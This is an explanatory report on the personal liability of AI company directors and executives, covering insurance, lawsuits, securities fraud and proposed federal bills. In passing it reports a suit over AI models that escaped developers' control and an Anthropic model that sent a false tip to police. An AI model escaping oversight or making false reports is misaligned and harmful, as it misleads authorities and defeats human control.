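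DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, falls under this law. So do Alibaba's operating companies in China, but its listed parent company is in the Cayman Islands, so the position of the parent's directors is more complicated. Chinese courts have not yet settled what gross negligence would mean for the release of an AI model.

The company can buy insurance against such claims, and an injured person may prefer to sue the company, which has more money. But the rule could matter a great deal if the company were bankrupt. It also favors caution more clearly than Delaware's rules do, since a released model is much more likely to injure outsiders than a halted one.

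## Directors' and officers' insurance and its gaps

Section 145(g) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company buy insurance for its directors that covers even liabilities the company could not indemnify, such as their share of a derivative settlement. For directors accused of bad faith, this insurance is often the only money available apart from their own.

### What a policy pays for

A directors' and officers' policy usually has three parts.

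| Part | When it pays | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side A | The company cannot or may not indemnify its leaders | Directors and officers |
| Side B | The company has indemnified them and wants the money back | The company |
| Side C | Someone sues the company itself; for a listed company, usually only over its shares or other securities | The company |

The company normally pays the first part of a claim, called the retention, before Side B or Side C pays anything. Side A usually has no retention, because the directors would have to pay it themselves.

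The limit is the most that insurers will pay for all claims in a policy period, usually a year. The three parts normally share one limit, and legal costs count against it, so an investors' suit against the company can use up money that directors need later. Many companies therefore buy extra cover for Side A only.

Few insurers will risk several hundred million dollars on one company, so brokers arrange a "tower" of policies from different insurers. Each policy starts to pay when the one below it has reached its limit.

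These policies are usually "claims-made", meaning that they cover claims brought during the policy period. A policy may also have a "retroactive date" and exclude conduct before it, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*

The date of a claim can determine whether directors are covered for releasing an AI model. Suppose a board releases a model in 2027, a disaster follows that autumn, and a shareholder sues in 2028. The 2028 policy applies, and if the insurer added an AI exclusion at the January renewal, the directors may have no cover for a decision they made before the exclusion existed. A company can often prevent this by telling its 2027 insurers about the disaster before that policy ends, so that a later suit counts as a 2027 claim.

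Insurers also treat related claims as one. Two suits filed in different years over the same flaw in a model might have to share a single year's coverage limit.

### Fraud, injury and damage

Nearly all policies exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crimes and illegal personal profit. But the exclusion usually applies only after a final court decision that the director did one of these things, and a settlement prevents such a decision.

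*RSUI v. Murdock* (2021) shows how much this wording can matter. A Delaware judge had found that David Murdock, the chief executive of the food company Dole, committed fraud when he bought out its other shareholders. Murdock settled before final judgment, so the Delaware Supreme Court held that the fraud exclusion did not apply. It also held that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insurance for a director's fraud.

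Both sides in an oversight suit therefore have a reason to settle. By settling, the directors avoid a finding of bad faith, and the shareholder avoids the risk that insurers will refuse to pay a judgment.

Exclusions for bodily injury and property damage could matter more after an AI accident. They exist because other policies, mainly general liability insurance, are meant to cover those harms. Their exact wording can determine whether they also exclude a shareholder's suit. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* distinguishes exclusions of claims "for" a type of harm from broader exclusions of claims "arising out of" it.

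Suppose that after the fatal hospital attack in the earlier example, a shareholder sues the AI company's directors for ignoring warnings. The suit asks the directors to repay the company's financial losses, so it is not *for* the patients' injuries. But it arguably *arises out of* those injuries, because without them the company would have had no losses to recover.

The company's general liability policy would probably not help the directors either. After a listeria outbreak, the ice cream company Blue Bell and its directors asked the company's general liability insurers to pay for their defense in the oversight suit. A federal appeals court ruled for the insurers. Judge Elrod (2023) wrote that the suit did not seek "damages because of bodily injury", though people had died. According to Justia's *Discover Property Cslty v. Blue Bell* (2023), the suit also did not allege an "occurrence",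 which in these policies means an accident, and either reason alone was enough.

The table assumes that none of the policies has an AI exclusion.

| Suit | General liability policy | Directors' policy that excludes claims "for" injury | Directors' policy that excludes claims "arising out of" injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' families sue the company | Probably pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
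| A shareholder sues directors over the release | Probably does not pay | Pays | May not pay |
| A shareholder sues directors over a halt | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |

Under the broader exclusion wording, directors could be uninsured for claims over a release that killed people but insured for claims over a halt. This gives them a financial reason for caution if they know what their policy excludes.

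Large companies can often negotiate policies that avoid this problem. Some policies restore cover for derivative suits or exempt Side A from the exclusion. Boeing's insurers paid a large settlement even though the suit followed 346 deaths.

### Who pays a $300 million settlement

In an invented example, a shareholder brings a derivative suit against ten directors of a solvent Delaware company. The directors settle for $300 million. The company has a $200 million insurance tower of four $50 million policies, and no exclusion applies.

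The company is not allowed to indemnify the directors for the settlement, so Side A pays from the first dollar. Each insurer in turn pays its $50 million, and the directors must pay the remaining $100 million themselves, or $10 million each if they split it equally. The company receives the whole $300 million and then pays the shareholder's lawyers. If the court awards them 20%, the company keeps $240 million.

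Small changes in the facts make a large difference to the directors.

| What changes | Insurers pay | The company pays | Directors pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $200 million | $0 | $100 million |
| The company also has $100 million of cover with only Side A | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| Legal costs have already used $20 million of the tower | $180 million | $0 | $120 million |
| The top two insurers have a valid AI exclusion | $100 million | $0 | $200 million |
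| Investors bring a direct suit instead, the retention is $10 million and the directors acted in good faith | $200 million | $100 million | $0 |

The table covers only the settlement. In the third row, the company has indemnified the directors' legal costs and claimed some of the money back under Side B. The directors would have been better off if the company had paid these costs without claiming any back. In the fourth row, the order of the insurers matters because, if the bottom two had the exclusion instead, the top two might argue that they owed nothing until someone had paid the first $100 million.

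A real shareholder would probably have accepted something close to $200 million. Collecting $10 million from each of ten people is slow, and some of them may not have it. A trial could also lead to a finding of fraud, which would end the insurance coverage. The amount of insurance may therefore affect the settlement as much as the harm the directors did.

### Who paid at Boeing, Facebook and Blue Bell

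Boeing's insurers paid the full $237.5 million to settle the suit over the 737 MAX crashes. The settlement agreement required them to pay Boeing "on behalf of Defendants", according to ISS, a firm that advises shareholders. Carrier Management (2021) reported that up to $29.7 million was for the shareholders' lawyers, which left Boeing at least $207.8 million. The crashes had cost Boeing about $20 billion, so the suit recovered roughly 1% of the loss.

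Directors' and officers' insurance paid for the $190 million settlement between Facebook's directors and its shareholders, according to the Reuters reporter Tom Hals. The shareholders had accused the directors of failing to stop privacy violations, including those in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and of overpaying in a $5 billion government settlement to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. They sought at least $7 billion (Insurance Journal, 2025). The case went to trial in July 2025 and settled after one day of testimony, and a Delaware court approved the settlement in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M*, 2026). The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the money and $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave the company about $128 million.

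Blue Bell's case is less clear. In 2020 a Delaware court approved a settlement worth more than $60 million, including $9 million in lawyers' fees, according to *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod* (Montgomery, 2020). It is not publicly clear who paid. The settlement ended a suit by investors in a related partnership. The Texas Lawbook noted that it did not end *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the oversight suit.

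The *Marchand* trial ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, although the testimony had raised doubts about how the board learned of problems. No ruling has become widely known since. If the judge finds that the directors acted in bad faith, they will owe damages that Blue Bell cannot pay on their behalf, and their insurers may have to decide whether ignoring a known duty counts as deliberate misconduct under the policy.

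### Two kinds of AI exclusion

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI losses. More than 90% of insured AI risk is still silent, according to the broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Since 2025, insurers have written AI exclusions for two different types of policy.

#### General liability policies

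The best-known exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers. Three ISO forms dated January 2026 let an insurer exclude claims arising out of generative AI from a general liability policy. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the policy's coverage for products and finished work, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

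The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition covers every leading chatbot.

Insurers had made 4,078 filings for AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, according to a count of state records reported by Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Most of the filings concerned general liability and other policies that small businesses commonly buy.

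But a filing only permits an insurer to use the form. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Someone at Verisk who helped write the forms did not know in July how many insurers were using them, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to say it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions.

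These forms can affect directors even though they do not change a director's own cover. A company without general liability insurance has to pay injured people itself, which increases the loss a shareholder can sue over and makes the company more likely to become insolvent and unable to indemnify its directors.

#### Directors' policies

W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for directors' and officers' policies and two other types of liability policy. It excludes claims over the use or development of AI, a company's AI policies and procedures, and breaches of legal duties concerning AI. National Law Review's *2025 Insurance Year in Review* reports that the exclusion could bar almost any claim related to AI, including claims over a company's statements about AI, and that vague definitions of AI make its limits hard to predict.

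This exclusion would leave a bank covered for most of its business, but a frontier AI company would have almost no cover. It would apply to a suit over a reckless release, and very probably to one over a halt, because a halt also concerns how the company develops AI. Unlike a bodily-injury exclusion, it would leave both decisions about equally uninsured.

It is unclear how many directors' policies contain such wording, because there is no public count like the one for general liability. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that several insurers have introduced absolute exclusions, and National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) found in May that insurers were only starting to add AI exclusions or lower limits for AI claims. Large companies negotiate their own wording, and a frontier developer's broker would presumably refuse an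 exclusion that made the policy nearly worthless.

### How AI companies cover themselves

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its insurance may not be enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to buy some cover at a reasonable price, or at all.

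These warnings concern the company's liabilities in general. The size of its directors' cover is not widely known, and American companies do not have to publish it.

Insurers sell some policies specifically for AI errors, but the limits are small. The German reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that no such cover exists.

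OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in late 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering self-insuring by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion that investors had provided. Anthropic was already using its own funds toward a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. By June 30, 2026, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

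Such reserves could pay the victims of a fairly large accident, but not a derivative settlement.

A captive insurer, an insurance company owned by its customer, might partly solve this. Fenwick reports growing interest in captives for AI risks that other insurers will not cover, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed setting one up. Since 2022, Delaware has let captives provide directors' insurance, including for settlements of derivative suits. The captive's policy must exclude losses from illegal personal profit, deliberate crime or fraud, or knowing violations of law if a final court decision establishes that such conduct occurred.

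In the $300 million example, a captive could pay the missing $100 million. The company would be little better off, because the money would come from an insurer that it owned and had funded. The directors would keep their savings, much as if the company had indemnified them. Delaware requires the company to disclose such a payment when it notifies shareholders of the settlement, and the shareholders could object in court.

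### Do insurers make boards more careful?

In theory, insurers could discipline a board without a judge or regulator. They could charge more when a company tests its models badly, require certain safeguards, or refuse to sell it a policy. Their money is at risk, so they have a reason to find out which companies are dangerous.

The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith tested this theory in the mid-2000s by interviewing brokers, lawyers, companies' risk managers and the underwriters who decide whom to insure and at what price. In *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), they found that underwriters did try to price each company's risk. Underwriters cared more about a company's "culture" and "character", such as whether executives were arrogant or too keen to take risks, than about formal arrangements such as the number of independent directors.

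*The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), from the same research, reports that insurers did not monitor how a company was run once they had sold it a policy, and did little to control legal costs after a suit began. Baker and Griffith thought the most likely explanation was that managers buy the insurance partly for their own benefit, with shareholders' money, and do not want the insurer supervising them.

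The price of directors' and officers' insurance is probably too small to affect a decision to launch a model. Suppose $300 million of cover costs $9 million a year, and underwriters triple the price because a company's safety staff have little influence. The company would pay an extra $18 million a year, which is small if delaying the model for three months would cost $400 million.

The interviews are almost 20 years old and did not concern AI. Some insurers now run simulated tests of a model before they cover its errors, which amounts to an outside audit. But these tests are for policies that cover the product, which usually have low limits, not for directors' insurance.

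Insurers may have more influence through the answers a company gives when it applies for cover. Help Net Security reports that underwriters now ask for evaluation results and descriptions of human oversight. If the policy incorporates those answers and they turn out to be wrong, the insurer may try to refuse a claim. A board whose company had promised outside tests before every release would then have another reason not to skip one. Companies can weaken this pressure by promising less, or by negotiating terms under which only the people responsible for a false answer lose their cover.

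David Sacks, an investor on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny directors cover because a safety problem had been reported internally. The risk of losing cover might make directors respond to reports faster, but it could also make managers reluctant to write them.

Insurers would put more pressure on a board by refusing cover than by raising its price, since many outside directors would not serve without Side A cover. Insurers came closest to refusing cover in the mid-1980s, but the shortage also led Delaware to allow exculpation, which reduced some of the pressure on directors.

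## Claims by injured people, investors and governments against individual leaders

Exculpation clauses cover only claims that directors breached their duties to the company or its shareholders. A charter works partly as an agreement among them, and the family of a patient who died in the hospital attack never agreed to it. People who bought shares because of a false prospectus are shareholders, but they sue under federal securities law, so the clause doesn't stop them either. The business judgment rule does not apply to either kind of claim. A director who would owe the company nothing for a careless launch could therefore still owe damages to injured people or investors.

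### Injured people must show that a leader took part

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can claim damages. Company leaders are personally liable for torts they committed, ordered or approved, even if they were acting for the company. Holding office does not by itself make them liable for the company's torts.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a board in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a woman put up extra lights outside her condominium. The directors of the owners' association ordered her to disconnect them because they broke its rules. She did so, and that night an intruder attacked her. The court let her sue the directors for negligence. It held that directors can be liable if they authorized the harmful conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed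 to act. The victim must also show that a reasonably careful person who knew what the directors knew would have acted differently.

This test is much stricter for directors than the one for a shareholder's suit, which requires gross negligence. In the earlier example, nine directors read that a determined user had a 3% to 20% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, and seven voted to release it. If someone then used the model to grow a virus that killed people in California, the victims' families could sue those seven for ordinary negligence. The two who voted to wait would have a good defense. The seven could point to their two hours of questions and the biologist's advice, and they would argue that the criminal, rather than the model, caused the deaths. Those arguments are serious obstacles for the families, but a jury might have to decide the case.

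California courts have mostly limited this kind of negligence claim to physical injury. A halt usually costs outsiders only money, so the rule gives the people who decide on a release a reason to be cautious.

Liability for taking part in a decision also gives other directors a reason to stay away from it. A director who never sees the test results is hard to sue for taking part, although less so in California, where the standard includes what a director "should have known." The duty of oversight discourages such avoidance because it requires directors to try to learn about the dangers that tests might reveal.

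Indemnification weakens both effects, because when outsiders sue, the company may pay the judgment against any director who acted in good faith. The company's general liability policy commonly covers directors for such claims too. A director's savings are therefore most at risk if the company is insolvent and its general liability policy excludes AI.

### The suits against Sam Altman and Character.AI's founders

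Most of the suits that name an AI executive concern chatbots and suicide. The table covers the main ones as of early December 2026.

| Suit | Leader sued | Main allegation about the release | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and related cases in California state court | Sam Altman | He brought forward the launch of GPT-4o and overruled safety staff | No known ruling on his personal liability |
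| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg v. OpenAI, in federal court | Sam Altman | OpenAI put profit ahead of users' safety | A judge let the case continue in April 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Sam Altman | He personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and deployment | No known ruling on his personal liability |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | They released the chatbot recklessly | Settled in 2026 |

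The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in August 2025. They alleged that Altman had moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behavior, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Their lawyers expect to present evidence that the safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's top researchers, quit over it, according to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

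Later plaintiffs have made the same claim. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. These allegations about Altman's own conduct matter legally because without them he would only be the head of a company that sold the product.

OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that at least 18 related cases are now grouped in California state court. In the federal case, Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the April ruling decided only that his estate could sue while his mother's estate pursued a separate case.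 The ruling did not address whether Altman was at fault.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and its founders after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that his death followed prolonged abuse by chatbots on the platform. She alleged that the founders had left Google because it considered their chatbot too risky to release, and had then released similar technology through their startup. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those for product liability. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented her, said the founders had to remain in the case because of their personal involvement in the product.

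After the ruling, the founders again asked the judge in August 2025 to dismiss the claims against them, arguing that they had no connection to Florida, according to Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). They had already made a similar argument in Texas, as MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) reports. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are not public, and no court decided whether the founders were liable.

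Altman lives in California, so he can't use the founders' argument in the California cases. He could try it against Florida, whose attorney general sued him and five OpenAI entities in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The attorney general alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, development, safety policies and deployment. Florida courts have held individuals liable under the state's consumer protection law if they took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. A chief executive nearly always has that authority, so delegating a launch would protect him less under this law than in a tort suit.

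None of these cases is mainly about an outside director's vote on a release. Four organizations filed another suit in San Francisco in November 2026 over models that had escaped their developers' control. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX entities as defendants, but no individuals, and seeks a court order instead of damages. Plaintiffs who want to change a company's conduct have little need to sue its directors.

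### Errors in a prospectus

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 exposed its directors to claims under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If the registration statement is false on an important point, or leaves out a fact that the law requires or that investors need to avoid being misled, buyers can sue the company, its underwriters, everyone who signed the statement and everyone who was a director when it took effect. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the prospectus.

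If the statement was false, the company has almost no defense. Directors can defend themselves by proving due diligence, which means that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement on reasonable grounds. They can rely more heavily on parts that a named expert has certified, such as audited accounts, but such an expert will rarely have certified a company's account of its own safety tests.

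*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows that being new to a board or trusting colleagues gives a director little protection from liability. BarChris built bowling alleys, and its prospectus overstated its sales and concealed its customers' failure to pay. Auslander, a banker, had joined the board as an outside director about a month before the offering. He had asked other banks about the company's reputation and accepted his colleagues' assurances. A federal judge held him liable because he had not checked the prospectus itself.

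Suppose an AI company's prospectus says that outside experts test every model before release, but the company skipped outside testing for two of its last ten models. A director who asked for a list of releases and the matching test reports would have found the mistake. A director who only asked the chief executive whether the statement was true would be in much the same position as Auslander.

Investors' damages can be very large. In a hypothetical example, a company makes a false statement when selling 500 million shares at $100 each, and investors sell at $60 after the truth is revealed. If the defendants prove that $25 of the $40 fall had other causes, damages are $15 a share, or $7.5 billion. An outside director who did not know the statement was false generally pays only in proportion to their own responsibility, but 1% of the responsibility would still mean paying $75 million.

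The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, considers it against public policy for a company to indemnify directors for section 11 damages. But the company is usually a defendant too, and it or its insurers pay the settlement. WorldCom could not pay after its bankruptcy, which is largely why its outside directors had to contribute.

Section 11 encourages companies to describe their risks at length. After Anthropic's warning about existential risks, a buyer could hardly claim that the company had hidden the possibility of a disaster.

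However, describing something as possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet discovered a software flaw that exposed users' data, then told shareholders that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let them sue over that statement (for fraud, not under section 11), and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Before Anthropic went public, one of its models had submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A prospectus that described such conduct only as a possibility would have invited a similar claim.

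Section 11 gives directors a good reason to learn about safety before a listing, but less reason afterward. Liability depends on whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect, so a reckless launch a year later does not make it false. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about the software company Slack. That becomes difficult once insiders start selling older shares on the same exchange.

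### When a safety promise becomes fraud

Federal law also prohibits fraud in any statement that could influence people who trade a company's shares, including blog posts and interviews. Under the main rule, Rule 10b-5, investors must show that the speaker knew an important statement was false or misleading, or recklessly ignored the truth. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of the deception. Courts generally presume reliance when a company's shares trade on a large exchange.

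A promise not to release unsafe models falls between a slogan and a statement of fact. The statements in the table are invented.

| Statement | Could it support a fraud suit? |
| --- | --- |
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Probably not, because it is too vague |
| "We will not release a model that we believe is unsafe" | Yes, if the speaker did not mean it or knew of plans to the contrary |
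| "Outside experts tested this model and found no serious danger" | Yes, if the speaker knew that this was false or recklessly ignored the truth |

In late November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also quotes his statement that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The first statement is a promise that depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. It would not become fraudulent if they later changed their minds about stopping, so a shareholder would need evidence, such as private messages, that Amodei did not mean it when he wrote it. The second statement describes a past event, which a shareholder could check against the company's records.

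Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid a penalty over this kind of assurance. After the first 737 MAX crash, he edited and approved a Boeing press release saying the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC said an internal review had already found a safety problem with the plane's flight control software. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. After the 2010 explosion, investors also sued Massey Energy and its leaders over statements about mine safety, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million.

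Like SB 53, fraud law gives leaders a reason to keep their safety promises but also a reason to promise less. A company can replace "we will run these four tests before release" with a sentence about its values and lose little in the market. It cannot drop every commitment, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act require published safety frameworks, but its executives can avoid repeating the details to investors. Directors who make no public statements are also much harder to sue than a chief executive who often speaks publicly. Fraud law is therefore likely to make companies' safety information less specific, with little effect on launches. Investors can bring the same kind of suit over misleading statements about a delayed product.

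### Criminal liability without intent

Prosecutors normally have to prove that an executive knew of a crime or intended it. The *responsible corporate officer doctrine* is an exception that allows a court to convict someone who had the authority to prevent certain violations and did not.

The main case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year, and wrote to him about both. Park asked his staff about Baltimore and learned that the executive in charge was dealing with the problem. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, they still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts of violating the federal food and drug statute, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

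The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The government had to prove only that Park had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so, not that he had handled the food or meant to break the law. An executive who was "powerless" to prevent the violation has a defense.

The penalty can be much worse than Park's. Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company, pleaded guilty after a 2010 salmonella outbreak. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

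The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not currently apply to AI releases because it requires an underlying crime. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship contaminated food, even if the shipper did not know it was contaminated. No federal statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe general-purpose model, and judges cannot create federal crimes. A narrow exception might apply to a company that sold a model for diagnosing disease, because the Act treats some medical software as a medical device.

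Ordinary criminal law still applies, but it generally requires proof of what the executive knew or intended. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey Energy's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of lying to investors about safety.

If Congress extended the *Park* rule to AI, executives with authority over a launch could be held liable even if they took no part in it. That would favor caution more consistently than tort law does. But a company might respond by giving formal authority to a safety officer who has little real power to stop a release, and competent people might refuse that job.

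### Bills in Congress

None of the main federal proposals on frontier AI is law. Most would punish companies, but at least two would apply to individuals. The table shows the status of each proposal in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage | Main penalties | Do the announced penalties target individuals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced in September 2026 | Up to 20 years in prison for people; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Yes |
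| National AI Charter Act | Framework only | Perjury for false safety certifications | Yes, executives |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Civil or criminal penalties in the original version | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Civil penalties; developers also liable for harm to outsiders | No |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | The government could block a model's release | No |
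| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | No |

The prison terms would apply to anyone who tried to violate or get around a ban on superintelligent AI or a pause on advanced development. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare them to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A "corporate death penalty" usually means dissolving the company.

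The proposal that would expose directors to 20 years in prison would push boards toward caution more strongly than any other. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which, read broadly, might cover models already on sale. A director facing that sentence would probably vote to halt any system close to meeting the definition, even if the company's lawyers thought a court would read it more narrowly.

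Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Jayapal's proposal would have executives sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. This would give executives a reason to ask staff what went wrong that quarter. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an executive who did not know a certification was false would not be guilty, and some might prefer to know less. Jayapal's plan would partly counter this by having an independent chief safety officer report to the board.

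The SAFE AI Act would put less direct pressure on individuals. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but mention no separate penalties for executives or directors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The company would pay first, but directors could still face an oversight suit if they knowingly let it break the statute.

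WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the original FRONTIER Act would allow civil or criminal penalties if a company did not comply. Criminal penalties do not automatically apply to executives. They would matter to a director mainly if the offense covered individuals or, as in *Park*, required no proof of intent. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a board would have fewer federal rules to break when it released a model.

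Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but their 56 of the 100 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. President Trump could also veto whatever passes.

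## What a board risks by halting

Directors of an AI company can legally pause a profitable product if the company decides alone, despite the common claim that a duty to maximize profit forbids it. No American court is known to have made a director pay damages for giving up revenue on safety or social grounds. But after a halt, investors may sue over earlier promises and the company may run short of money, and an agreement with rivals to halt together may break antitrust law.

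### What a shareholder would have to prove

A shareholder who objects to a halt has to overcome the business judgment rule. The table shows the claims they could try.

| Claim | What the shareholder must prove | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carelessness | The directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves | An exculpation clause normally bars damages |
| Waste | The company gave up an asset for so little that no reasonable person would have agreed | The company still has the model |
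| Bad faith | The directors knowingly acted against the company's interests | Directors who fear a disaster are usually trying to protect the company |
| Abandoning profit, at an ordinary corporation | The directors pursued another goal and did not believe the halt would ever benefit shareholders | A disaster would hurt shareholders too |
| Failure to balance, at a public benefit corporation | The directors were uninformed or had a conflict, or no person of sound judgment would have approved the halt | Few shareholders own enough shares to sue, and exculpation normally applies |

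Waste requires an exchange, and a company that halts a model doesn't exchange anything. Deleting a finished model would come closer to waste, since the company may have spent billions of dollars to make it. But a board that deleted a model to prevent its imminent theft would have an obvious reason. A shareholder might also call it waste to pay for idle data centers, but that claim would probably fail too, because the company received the right to use them in return for its payment.

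Bad faith depends on the directors' motives. A director who halts a model to help a rival is plainly disloyal. It is less obvious how a court would treat a director who belongs to a group campaigning for an AI pause, but a recent Disney case gives a good indication.

### Disney, the Chicago Cubs and Ford

In early 2022, Florida's legislature considered a bill to limit teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in schools. The Walt Disney Company at first took no public position, which angered many of its employees and creative partners. The board held a special meeting on March 8, and the next day the chief executive, Bob Chapek, told shareholders that Disney opposed the bill. The legislature responded in April by voting to dissolve the special district that let Disney govern the land around its resort. Disney's shares fell from $145.70 at the start of March to $91.84 in mid-July.

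Kenneth Simeone, a Disney shareholder, asked to inspect the company's records because he suspected that directors had put their own politics ahead of the company. In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled against him. She found that his stated purposes were really his lawyers', that he had no credible basis to suspect wrongdoing because he was only "critiquing a business decision", and that Disney had already given him every document he needed.

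Much of Will's reasoning in the Disney case would help a board that halted a model. She reasoned that Disney's directors could treat employee morale as a business reason, since the company's profits depend on its staff. An AI company whose best researchers threatened to quit over a launch could make the same argument. Some of the directors were allegedly involved with a nonprofit that opposed the bill, but Will held that this did not by itself create a conflict of interest. By the same logic, membership alone in a group that wants a pause should not disqualify a director from voting on one.

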